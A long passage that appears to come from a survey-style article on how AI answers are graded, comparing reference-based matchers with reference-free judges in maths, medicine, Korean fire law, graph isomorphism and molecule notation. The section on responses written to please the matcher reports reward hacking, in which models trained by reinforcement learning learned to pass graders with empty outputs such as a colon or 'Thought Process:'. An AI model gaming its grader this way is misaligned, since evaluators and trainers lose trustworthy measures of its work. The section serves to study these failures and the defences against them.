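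Math-Verify also makes mistakes, and when a language model correctly accepts a response that Math-Verify rejects, the model's π falls. But DeepSeek V3 disagreed with Math-Verify on at most about 1% of these responses, so Math-Verify was probably almost always right, unless the two made the same mistakes.

### Agreement on answers in words

A language model is least necessary for comparing mathematical answers, so Chandak and colleagues turned to MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They removed the options and used the correct one as the reference answer. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 different MMLU-Pro questions and all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, giving 800 and 792 responses respectively.

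Two of the researchers independently graded every response, using web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, where they graded four responses at once. The comparison uses only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders thought were specific enough and had only one correct answer.

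On both benchmarks, π was highest between the two people, slightly lower for the matchers, lower still for all the reference-free judges, and lowest for multiple choice. Larger matchers such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama-4-Scout agreed with a person about as well as the second person did, and even Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, was nearly as good.

More than 80% of the errors made by the two strongest judges, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were false acceptances. The judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of the tested models, while the matchers' estimates were close to those of the human graders.

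This level of agreement is recent. Llama 2 7B Chat, from July 2023, already seemed to agree with people at least as well as multiple choice did, but Chandak and colleagues don't consider models of that generation good enough to serve as matchers.

### Why the reference answer helps

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double their volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Gemma-3 27B, a model from Google, replied 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. The reference answer is 0 J/K, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains.

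A matcher can reject Gemma's response without knowing any thermodynamics, since 2.89 is not 0. A reference-free judge has to work out the entropy itself, and if it leaves out the surroundings, as Gemma did, it will get the same result and accept the response. The judge prompt that Chandak and colleagues used keeps the rule that a number must be within 1% of the true value, although the judge isn't given that value and has to calculate it.

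Judging can therefore be about as hard as answering. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and MATH, both by having them answer freely and by having them judge one option at a time. The two accuracies were close, and smaller models were worse at judging the options. The judging test was strict because a mistake on any option counted as failure. Grading a single response is easier, but it still requires knowledge of the subject.

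The problem grows as the tested models improve, because their mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which a reference-free verifier rejected 68% of the wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A matcher can avoid much of this if the answers are short, because "0 J/K" is equally easy to recognise whether the problem was simple or hard.

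The same pattern appeared when Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested graders on business and finance questions in *No Free Labels* (2025). Chandak and colleagues report that in these tests, small language models with a reference answer graded better than larger models without one.

### Costs and rankings

Chandak and colleagues found that evaluating 17 models on the two benchmarks with free-form answers cost no more than with multiple choice when DeepSeek V3 was the matcher, and less when the smaller Llama-4-Scout was, even though the matcher runs on every response. These totals include the cost of generating the responses.

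The saving comes from the tested models, which all wrote longer responses when given options. They typically solved the problem first, then looked for their result among the options. If it wasn't there, they started again or went through the options one by one. The matcher adds little to the total by reading a response and a reference answer, though it would account for more on a benchmark with very short responses.

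The two methods also rank models differently. When models had to answer without options, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the rankings on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama-4-Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the developers of these three models had optimised them for conversation, where nobody supplies options. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which had looked nearly solved, fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best model scored 60%.

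Changing the matcher had much less effect. DeepSeek V3, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-4B produced slightly different rankings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers saw no sign that a matcher favoured responses from its own model. They still recommend using the same matcher for every model on a benchmark. If the matcher's weights are public, others can repeat the evaluation even after a company has withdrawn its commercial models.

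*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* supports the case against multiple choice with a larger comparison of 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at using the options, and making the wrong options harder didn't reliably prevent this. The wrong option a model picked was also a poor guide to the mistake it had made. For example, when Gemma was given options for the entropy question, it calculated 2.88 J/K, didn't find that number among them and picked the closest one, 3.2 J/K. Someone who saw only that choice might suspect an arithmetic error, even though Gemma's arithmetic was correct.

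### What the human grades can establish

The two human graders compared each response with the reference answer, as the matchers did, because the questions cover too many specialist subjects for anyone to grade from knowledge alone. A high π therefore shows that a matcher compares answers as people do, but π doesn't measure whether the reference answers are right. If a reference answer is wrong, the graders and the matcher will usually make the same mistake, which counts as agreement when π is calculated.

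People and matchers also followed nearly the same rules. Both allowed numbers to differ by 1%, and both required a response to cover everything in the reference answer. The reference-free judges' prompt included the first rule but not the second, which makes no sense without a reference answer. Instead, it required a full answer that wasn't vague. Some of these judges' false acceptances may therefore be true answers with less detail than the reference. This can hardly explain the gap between 0.72 and 0.98 on MATH, where most answers are a single number or formula.

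The results also apply only to questions with one correct answer, because the researchers removed ambiguous questions. The gap between matchers and judges should be smaller, and could reverse, on questions where the benchmark stores only one of several correct answers, such as the one about Beijing's former name.

### Higher error rates in other studies

Some published error rates for language-model graders are far higher. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based matcher accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

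To compare these rates with the results above, suppose that 50 of 100 responses are correct. The language model would then reject about 8 of the correct responses and accept about 17 of the incorrect ones, which gives a π of about 0.50. This is lower than the π of the rules (about 0.90), the 1.7-billion-parameter matcher (0.97), and even DeepSeek V3 without a reference answer (0.72).

This result may contradict the earlier ones, depending on whether the language model received a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi define model-based verifiers as models that judge a response against a reference, but they don't specify this one's input or size. If it had no reference answer, a high rate of false acceptances is unsurprising for a weak judge. If it had one, the figure shows that some models match answers badly even in mathematics. Either way, evaluators should test a matcher on their own questions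 before relying on it.

Other results in the survey also suggest that language-model graders tend to accept too many wrong answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical responses, was an exception. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses, which researchers had made by corrupting answers, but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On hard items, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points for general-purpose models and 8 for the best systems. Models trained for grading were more accurate, but still failed to recognize some valid ways of writing an answer.

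Graders make similar mistakes, so combining several of them helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli estimated that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent graders.

### Responses written to please the matcher

Chandak and colleagues tested the matcher on models' attempts to answer the questions, not on responses that exploit its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can produce such responses, because a model rewarded for every accepted response will repeat whatever gets accepted.

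Some graders can be fooled by responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), submitted responses such as a colon or a stock opening phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. By the end of one model's training against a grader with this weakness, 94.26% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

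A matcher can fail in these ways and still reach near-human agreement on ordinary responses. A sample of sincere answers contains hardly any responses that are just a colon, so π doesn't measure how a matcher would grade them. Evaluators can test for these failures by adding empty and evasive responses to the sample. Zhao and colleagues also trained a grader on cut-off responses labelled as wrong, and it then accepted only 0.1% of empty responses. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside matching, because a model that does well only with the matcher is suspect.

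Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a matcher with 1.5 billion parameters, to check the responses that the rules reject. They trained it on 638,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from larger language models. Some of the false rejections in this data came from real responses, and others were synthetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, using TinyV during training improved the resulting models by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. However, this arrangement doesn't protect against a lone colon, because the rules reject it and it then goes to TinyV, which might accept it. TinyV's false acceptance rate therefore matters, but Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues don't report it.

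## Answers that only a specialist can match

A matcher needs only a little school biology to accept "through tiny holes in the leaf" as a match for "through the stomata". Answers in medicine, law or advanced mathematics can require far more. The matcher may have to know that two technical names mean the same thing, or which differences matter in the field. It may also have to work out whether two expressions are equal.

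| Reference answer | Response | What the matcher has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin lymphoma | Hodgkin's disease | Recognise two names for one cancer |
| Infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus* | Bacterial endocarditis | Decide whether the missing bacterium matters |
| $\prod_{n \ge 1} (1 + t^n)$ | $\prod_{n \ge 1} \frac{1}{1 - t^{2n-1}}$ | Derive that the two products are equal |

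Technical names are the easiest to handle because most can be looked up in a reference book, but they can still mislead a matcher that relies on everyday meanings. For example, *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Korean fire-safety decree that defines a "windowless floor" as any storey above ground whose usable openings add up to no more than a thirtieth of its floor area. An answer describing a storey with a few small windows can therefore match the reference "windowless floor", even though the two seem to contradict each other.

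Endocarditis is an infection of the heart's inner lining. Both answers in the table name it, but only the reference identifies the bacterium. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) use this pair to show that two physicians can describe a condition differently and still choose the same treatment, so they want a matcher to accept the response. Chandak and colleagues' prompt would reject it because it contains less information than the reference. A specialist might also object that the choice of antibiotic depends on the bacterium. The matcher therefore needs medical knowledge and a rule about which details count.

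For the two products, the matcher has to do some algebra. Since $1 + t^n = (1 - t^{2n})/(1 - t^n)$,

$$\prod_{n \ge 1} (1 + t^n) = \prod_{n \ge 1} \frac{1 - t^{2n}}{1 - t^n} = \prod_{n \ge 1} \frac{1}{1 - t^{2n-1}}.$$

The numerators contain exactly the even exponents, so they cancel every even factor in the denominators and leave the odd ones. Both products are about 2.384 at $t = 0.5$, which supports the result, but a program has to cut off the infinite products to calculate this.

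### Principia VerifyBench

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) assembled advanced problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Math-Verify often failed on such answers. In one case, it didn't match the response $-4in$ to the reference $-4n\mathrm{i}$, where $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit. In another, the two formulas differed mainly in whether an index was called $m$ or $n$, and the reference began with the words "The generating function is".

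The researchers built Principia VerifyBench to check their preference for OpenAI's o3 over Math-Verify as the matcher. They sampled 100 pairs of answers that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only o3 had accepted. Two people from a group of eight labelled each pair, and the researchers kept the 168 pairs on which both gave the same definite verdict. These labels agreed with o3 on 158 pairs (94.05%) and with Math-Verify on the other 10 (5.95%).

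Neither percentage is a general accuracy. Exactly one matcher was right about each pair, so the two figures add up to 100%, and the test leaves out every pair that both matchers graded correctly. If the two disagree on 5% of all pairs and are both right about the rest, Math-Verify's accuracy is 95.3% and o3's is 99.7%. If they disagree on 40%, the accuracies are 62.4% and 97.6%, but Principia VerifyBench gives the same result in both cases.

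The labels do show that o3 was more accurate than Math-Verify, both when it accepted a pair and when it rejected one. Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 pairs, and people considered only 5 of these equivalent. Of the 75 pairs that o3 accepted, they considered 70 equivalent. Math-Verify's 88 false acceptances don't contradict the evidence that rule-based matchers rarely accept wrong answers, because the researchers deliberately collected such cases.

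They also tested language models that other groups had trained specially for grading, and general models that simply received a grading prompt:

| Matcher | Type | Agreement with people | Pairs right, of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier 3B | Specialised | 81.55% | 137 |
| general-verifier 1.5B | Specialised | 82.74% | 139 |
| CompassVerifier 7B | Specialised | 88.69% | 149 |
| CompassVerifier 32B | Specialised | 91.66% | 154 |
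| Qwen3-4B | General | 92.26% | 155 |
| Qwen3-14B | General | 93.45% | 157 |
| o3 | General | 94.05% | 158 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 94.64% | 159 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 95.24% | 160 |

Every general model did better than every specialised one, even though Gupta and Joshi's survey found that training for grading usually helps. But the largest CompassVerifier was only one pair behind Qwen3-4B, and only five pairs separated the best and worst general models. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the specialised models' low recall. That fits the CompassVerifier models, which rejected 13% to 35% of the equivalent pairs. By contrast, the general-verifier model had 93% recall, but 17% of the pairs it accepted weren't equivalent.

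A training experiment gives another reason not to treat these percentages as accuracies. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on problems with complex answers, using different matchers to assign the rewards. The model's average score across several benchmarks was 13.3 before training. It rose to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B as the matcher and to 16.3 with Math-Verify, but fell to 9.5 with general-verifier. Math-Verify was therefore more useful for training than general-verifier, although it had judged only 10 pairs correctly, compared with 139 for general-verifier. When the researchers trained the model on a dataset with mostly numerical answers instead, the scores with all three matchers were between 28.7 and 30.5.

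It is less clear how well any of these models can derive that two answers are equal. The Math-Verify failures that Aggarwal and colleagues describe involve reordered terms, renamed variables and extra words. Recognising that such answers match takes careful reading more than mathematics. Testing whether a model can derive an equality would require pairs like the two infinite products.

### Verdicts that contradict each other

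A language model usually compares one pair of answers at a time, so its verdicts may contradict each other. Aggarwal and colleagues ran into this when they generated new training problems, which had no reference answers yet. They had GPT-OSS-120B solve each problem eight times so that the most common answer could serve as the reference. To count how often each answer occurred, they had the model compare the answers in pairs. Sometimes it found that $a_1$ matches $a_2$ and that $a_2$ matches $a_3$, but that $a_1$ doesn't match $a_3$.

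Equality is transitive, so at least one of these verdicts must be wrong. Such contradictions reveal errors without human labels. They also show that a grade can depend on which form of the answer a benchmark stores. This matcher accepts both $a_1$ and $a_3$ when the reference is $a_2$, but rejects $a_3$ when the reference is $a_1$.

You can't tell from three answers alone which verdict is wrong, but the other answers can help. Suppose answers 1 to 4 all mean the same thing, answers 5 to 8 all mean something else, and the model's only mistake is matching 4 with 5. A program that joins all matching answers would put all eight into one group, and the vote would look unanimous.

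To prevent this, Aggarwal and colleagues check each match against the other six answers. In the example, answers 1, 2 and 3 match 4 but not 5, while 6, 7 and 8 match 5 but not 4. All six contradict the match between 4 and 5, so the program removes it. A match survives only if enough of the other answers are consistent with it (the threshold is 0.6). The program then joins the remaining matches into groups, and a group supplies the reference answer if it contains at least five of the eight answers. Here both groups have four, so the program discards the problem.

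The resulting groups are consistent, but the answer in the largest group can still be wrong. If GPT-OSS-120B makes the same mistake in five of its eight attempts, that mistake becomes the reference answer.

### When two diagnoses match

Nori and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A physician or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to a diagnosis. The matcher, o3, compares this diagnosis with the published one and gives a score from 1 to 5, following a rubric that physicians wrote:

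- 5: the same diagnosis, or a strictly more specific one whose added details are correct and directly related.
- 4: the right disease, but with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong. Treatment would remain largely the same.
- 3: the right general category, but with a major error in the cause, the site or an essential detail, or with an unrelated diagnosis added.
- 2 or 1: a largely or completely wrong diagnosis.

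A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, so whether it matches depends on whether its difference from the reference would change the patient's care. "Hodgkin's disease" gets a 5 when the reference is "Hodgkin lymphoma". "Bacterial endocarditis" would presumably get a 4 if the reference also names the bacterium.

If the response names a bacterium and the reference doesn't, the rubric allows a 5 as long as the bacterium is correct. The reference alone isn't enough to check that, so o3 also receives the full case file. Part of its task is then to verify the answer, although the file makes this much easier than diagnosing the patient from scratch.

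Microsoft's physicians checked o3's grading by grading 56 diagnoses from the team's best AI system and 56 from human participants themselves. They disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112. In four of those five, they thought o3 had rejected a correct diagnosis. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement similar to Scott's π, was 0.87 for the human diagnoses and 0.70 for the AI's.

The lower value is less bad than it looks, because a few disagreements can reduce κ sharply. If 90% of the AI's 56 diagnoses were marked correct and three verdicts differed, κ would be about 0.70. With two, it would be 0.80. The sample is large enough to show that o3 usually agrees with these physicians, but too small to show that it grades the AI system less reliably than it grades people.

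Specialists can also decide in advance which diagnoses should count. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 333 cases and listed acceptable alternatives to the reference diagnosis. Matching then requires fewer medical decisions, but a correct diagnosis that the clinicians didn't think of will still be marked wrong.

Showing a language model the correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a sound grade. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), two physicians and two senior medical interns scored models' reasoning about 40 rare cases, using a rubric with seven criteria, including the accuracy of the diagnosis, the discussion of alternatives and the clarity of the writing. Four language models then graded 142 failures, which the experts had scored at most 0.25 out of 1. These graders received the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, and a score of at least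 0.75 counted as approval.

GPT-4o-mini approved 47.9% of the failures, a small DeepSeek model approved 56.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B approved 88.7%. Medical training didn't make HuatuoGPT-o1-8B a stricter grader, since it approved all 138 failures for which it produced a valid score.

These percentages cover failures on all seven criteria, so they are not error rates for matching diagnoses alone. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the poor discussions of alternatives. Llama approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses. All four models are small and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so the study is mainly a warning against using small models for this task.

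In one case, automated graders gave full marks to a wrong diagnosis even though they had the reference answer. The correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. The response mentioned signs of this condition but concluded that the patient had duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the small intestine. Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute such mistakes to fluent, confident reasoning in the response. If they are right, extracting the final diagnosis first should help, because the matcher would then compare two short names without the persuasive text.

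### Legal answers and extra detail

Matchers can also be too strict, especially when the reference answer is short. Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and used the agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o did the matching. Its prompt asked whether a response was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the reference. Two of the researchers then graded a set of responses, which GPT-4o had also written, and compared their verdicts with those of the matcher:

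| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: accept | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: reject | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with people's on 88.3% of the responses, which gives a π of about 0.74. Almost all the disagreements were false rejections. GPT-4o rejected 15% of the responses that people considered correct, so the measured accuracy was 62.1% instead of 72.0%.

One question was where fire detectors are unnecessary on a vehicle ramp that is open to the outside air. The agency cited an exemption for places such as barns, where air flows in from outside, and recommended consulting the local fire station. The response listed eight exemptions, including that one. The researchers accepted the response, but GPT-4o rejected it. Chae and colleagues conclude that the matcher tends to penalise responses that are more specific than a short reference, though they also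 mention that it rejected correct responses that were too vague.

The prompt may be partly responsible, because it has no rule about extra detail. There is also some reason to reject this response, since most of the eight exemptions have nothing to do with an open ramp, and someone who needs an answer would still have to pick out the relevant one.

In one of the few false acceptances, the response named the wrong authority. The question was when a military building needs its first fire inspection if nobody knows when its use was approved. The agency's reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense about the date, while the response recommended asking the fire service. GPT-4o accepted the response, perhaps because both answers advise asking an authority.

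The two human graders weren't legal specialists, but they had the official replies and the relevant regulations, and they agreed closely (κ = 0.88). They could still have made the same mistakes because they lacked legal training.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that a non-specialist missed. A language model had described how engineers tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. A model developer and a subject expert both noticed that important information was missing, but only the expert noticed that the tests were in the wrong order. If only people like the developer label the responses, a matcher can overlook such errors and still agree with every label.

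### When the matcher disagrees with the reference

More knowledge of the subject has helped matchers so far, but it may also lead a matcher to grade by its own knowledge when that conflicts with the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing reference answers with wrong ones.

For each question, they prepared two references, the original and a wrong replacement, and two responses in full sentences, one agreeing with each reference. This gives four combinations, and the right verdict for each follows from the design. One item has the unfinished sentence "Iceland is made up of a series of", with the original reference "volcanoes" and the replacement "glaciers":

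| Reference | Response | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Iceland is composed of a series of volcanoes. | Match |
| Volcanoes | Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers. | No match |
| Glaciers | Iceland is composed of a series of volcanoes. | No match |
| Glaciers | Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers. | Match |

The second half is no harder than the first for a matcher that only compares the two answers. GPT-5 generated plausible replacements, such as "Glaciers". For a second version of the test, the researchers drew random replacements of the same type from the other answers in the same dataset, so that a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number.

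They tested 13 language models on four datasets. The effect was largest on SciQ, a collection of science questions, with random replacements. These are some of the results:

| Matcher | Accuracy with original references | Accuracy with wrong references |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% |
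| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

When the references were wrong, GPT-4o graded no better than chance because it rejected most responses, whether or not they matched the reference. It correctly rejected 85.5% of the responses that disagreed with the wrong reference, but accepted only 14.0% of those that agreed with it. It usually rejected these false answers even though its task was only to compare them with the reference. GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the responses that agreed with the wrong reference.

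When the reference was wrong, GPT-4o's errors were mostly false rejections, while those of the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B were mostly false acceptances. The Qwen model accepted 92.7% of the responses that matched the wrong reference, but also 76% of those that gave the true answer and so didn't match.

Lee and colleagues argue that the weakness persists as models become more capable, and call it a fundamental limitation of current language-model judges. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the larger of the ordinary Qwen models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, perhaps because they knew more of the answers. But the weakness had almost disappeared in GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and was the most capable model in the study. It lost 2.3 points on SciQ, and at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets with either kind of replacement.

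Training models to reason may be part of the explanation. With wrong references, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 36 points higher than the ordinary version, though the gain for Qwen3-4B was less than 4 points. Asking a model to reason is not enough. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to do so, its loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. They read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge instead of the reference. For plausible replacements, however, reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

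A matcher's confidence in its own answer also seems to affect its accuracy. The losses were larger for facts that never change than for recent or changing ones. Lee and colleagues also took questions where a matcher's own answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the replacement reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. The matchers could apparently follow the original reference even though it contradicted their own answers, presumably because they were less confident in those answers.

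This is mildly reassuring for specialist questions, because a matcher often can't answer them itself and so has little basis for overruling the reference. The risk is greater when the matcher would confidently give an outdated answer, for example because a regulation has changed since its training. Some real benchmarks also contain wrong references. Explicitly instructing GPT-4o to rely only on the reference helped, but it still lost 34.1 points on SciQ.

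Evaluators can run the same test on their own matcher before using it. They don't need a specialist to label the results, because swapping the references determines the right verdicts.

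## Graphs, molecules and database queries: comparison of structured answers

Some questions ask for a structure, such as a network, a molecule or a database query. People can write the same structure in very different ways, and a small change to the text can produce a different structure. Programs can make most of these comparisons exactly, so a matcher seldom has to rely on a language model to judge whether two answers match.

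### Graphs with and without fixed names

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of edges, each of which joins two vertices. People usually write a graph as a list of its edges. The lists "1–2, 2–3" and "3–2, 2–1" describe the same path through three vertices, because neither the order of the edges nor the order of the vertices within an edge matters.

If the question fixes the names of the vertices, sorting is enough to compare two graphs. Suppose the question is which pairs of the computers A, B, C and D have a cable between them. The matcher puts the two names in each edge of the response into alphabetical order, sorts the edges, deletes duplicates and does the same for the reference answer. The response is right if the two lists are identical.

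Other questions don't specify names for the vertices, such as "What is the smallest graph in which every vertex has three neighbours and every closed loop has at least five edges?" The only correct answer is the Petersen graph, which has 10 vertices and 15 edges. But a response can number the vertices in any order, so even after sorting, 30,240 different edge lists describe this graph. The matcher must check whether some renaming of the vertices turns one list into the other, a problem called graph isomorphism. Ten vertices allow 3,628,800 renamings and twenty allow more than two quintillion, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

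### Colour refinement

Colour refinement avoids most of this work by sorting the vertices into groups. A renaming that turns one graph into the other can only map a vertex to one in the same group. For example, graphs A and B both contain the path 1–2–3–4–5, but A also has the edge 2–6, while B has the edge 3–6.

The program first colours every vertex by its number of neighbours. Both graphs have one vertex with three neighbours, two vertices with two and three vertices with one, so the colours don't tell them apart yet. The program then lists the colours of each vertex's neighbours:

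| Vertex | Colour in A | Neighbours' colours in A | Colour in B | Neighbours' colours in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Renaming the vertices can only change which rows these entries appear in. Vertex 2 in A has three neighbours, coloured 1, 1 and 2. The only vertex in B with three neighbours has neighbours coloured 1, 2 and 2, so it can't correspond to vertex 2 in A, and the graphs are different.

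If the two graphs still agree, the program treats each combination of a vertex's own colour and its neighbours' colours as a new colour, and repeats the comparison. It stops when no group of same-coloured vertices splits further, which takes at most $n-1$ splits for $n$ vertices. If every vertex then has its own colour, only one renaming is possible, and the program can check it edge by edge.

If several vertices still share a colour, the result can be inconclusive. For example, every vertex in a ring of six has two neighbours, and so does every vertex in a graph made of two separate triangles. All twelve vertices therefore keep the same colour, even though only the ring is connected. The same happens whenever all vertices have the same number of neighbours. Colour refinement therefore can't distinguish the Petersen graph from the 18 other connected graphs with ten vertices and three neighbours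 per vertex, all of which would be wrong answers to the question above.

### Canonical labelling

To fix this, the program can give one vertex its own colour and refine again. If it picks vertex 1 in the ring 1–2–3–4–5–6, its neighbours 2 and 6 separate from the rest, and then 3 and 5 separate from 4. The groups have sizes 1, 2, 2 and 1. In the two triangles, the groups are the chosen vertex, the two others in its triangle, and the three in the other triangle, so the sizes are 1, 2 and 3. The program gets these sizes whichever of the six vertices it picks, so none of them can correspond to vertex 1 of the ring, and the graphs are different.

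McKay and Piperno (2013), in *Practical graph isomorphism, II*, explain how programs such as McKay's nauty turn this idea into a canonical form. While some group still contains several vertices, the program singles out each of them in turn and refines after every choice. Once all vertices have different colours, the program rewrites the graph using the colours as vertex names. Different choices can produce different graphs, so the program keeps the one that ranks highest under a fixed rule. The original names don't affect the result, so isomorphic graphs always get the same edge list.

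For the ring, there are six choices for the first vertex and two for the second, after which every vertex has its own colour. This gives 12 sequences of choices instead of 720 renamings. All 12 lead to the same edge list because of the ring's symmetry. Nauty detects such symmetries and skips most of the repeated work.

The benchmark can store the canonical form of the reference answer and check whether the canonical form of each model's response is the same string. Both forms must come from the same program with the same settings, since different programs can produce different canonical forms. No known method is guaranteed to be fast on every graph, but around 1980 the program that became nauty could handle very regular graphs with hundreds of vertices, and models rarely write answers close to that size.

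### Molecules

A molecule is a graph whose vertices are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. Graphs A and B, for example, are the carbon skeletons of 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane, which have the same formula. Molecules are usually easier to compare than plain graphs, because the program can use the chemical elements as starting colours.

Chemists often write molecules as SMILES strings, which list the atoms along a walk through the molecule and usually omit the hydrogen. Ethanol is `CCO` if the walk starts at the carbon end and `OCC` if it starts at the oxygen. If the reference answer is `CCO`, exact match wrongly rejects `OCC`. Comparing chemical formulas accepts `OCC` but also wrongly accepts `COC`, which is dimethyl ether, a different molecule with the same formula (C₂H₆O) but with its oxygen between the two carbons.

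In a canonical SMILES string, an algorithm sets the order of the atoms. RDKit, a free chemistry library, turns both `CCO` and `OCC` into `CCO` but leaves `COC` as it is. As with graphs, other programs may order the atoms differently, so the matcher has to convert both the response and the reference answer itself, even if the response is labeled canonical.

InChI, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's identifier, is also canonical and divides the description into layers. Ethanol is `InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3` and dimethyl ether is `InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-3-2/h1-2H3`. Both have the same formula layer, but they differ in the next layer, which lists the connections. The carbons are numbered 1 and 2 and the oxygen 3, so ethanol's chain is 1-2-3, while dimethyl ether's is 1-3-2 because the oxygen is in the middle.

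A canonical string settles whether two descriptions agree, but a chemist still has to decide which details the description should include. Three kinds of difference cause most of the trouble:

| Pair | Difference | Question for which both can count | Question for which only one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-alanine and D-alanine | Mirror images | Which amino acid has a methyl group as its side chain? | Which form of alanine do cells build into proteins? |
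| 2-pyridone and 2-hydroxypyridine | Position of a hydrogen atom and of double bonds | What forms when 2-chloropyridine reacts with hydroxide? | Which of the two forms predominates in water? |
| Acetic acid and acetate | One hydrogen ion | Which substance makes vinegar sour? | Which form predominates in blood? |

L-alanine and D-alanine are mirror images, so they differ only in stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space. The SMILES string for L-alanine is `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`, and the one for D-alanine is `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O`. The extra `@` is easy to get wrong. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) use L-alanine as the example for comparing nine notations, but their SMILES string with stereochemistry is for D-alanine. Without stereochemistry, both forms are written `CC(N)C(=O)O`, so a matcher that compares only these shorter strings accepts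 either one.

2-pyridone and 2-hydroxypyridine are tautomers, meaning they turn into each other when a hydrogen atom moves and the double bonds shift. Their ordinary canonical SMILES strings differ, but they have the same standard InChI, which treats the hydrogen as shared between the nitrogen and the oxygen. Standard InChI doesn't do this for every pair of tautomers. Acetone and its enol, in which a hydrogen has moved from a carbon to the oxygen, get different identifiers. Anyone who uses InChI to match answers therefore accepts its designers' decisions about which tautomers count as the same.

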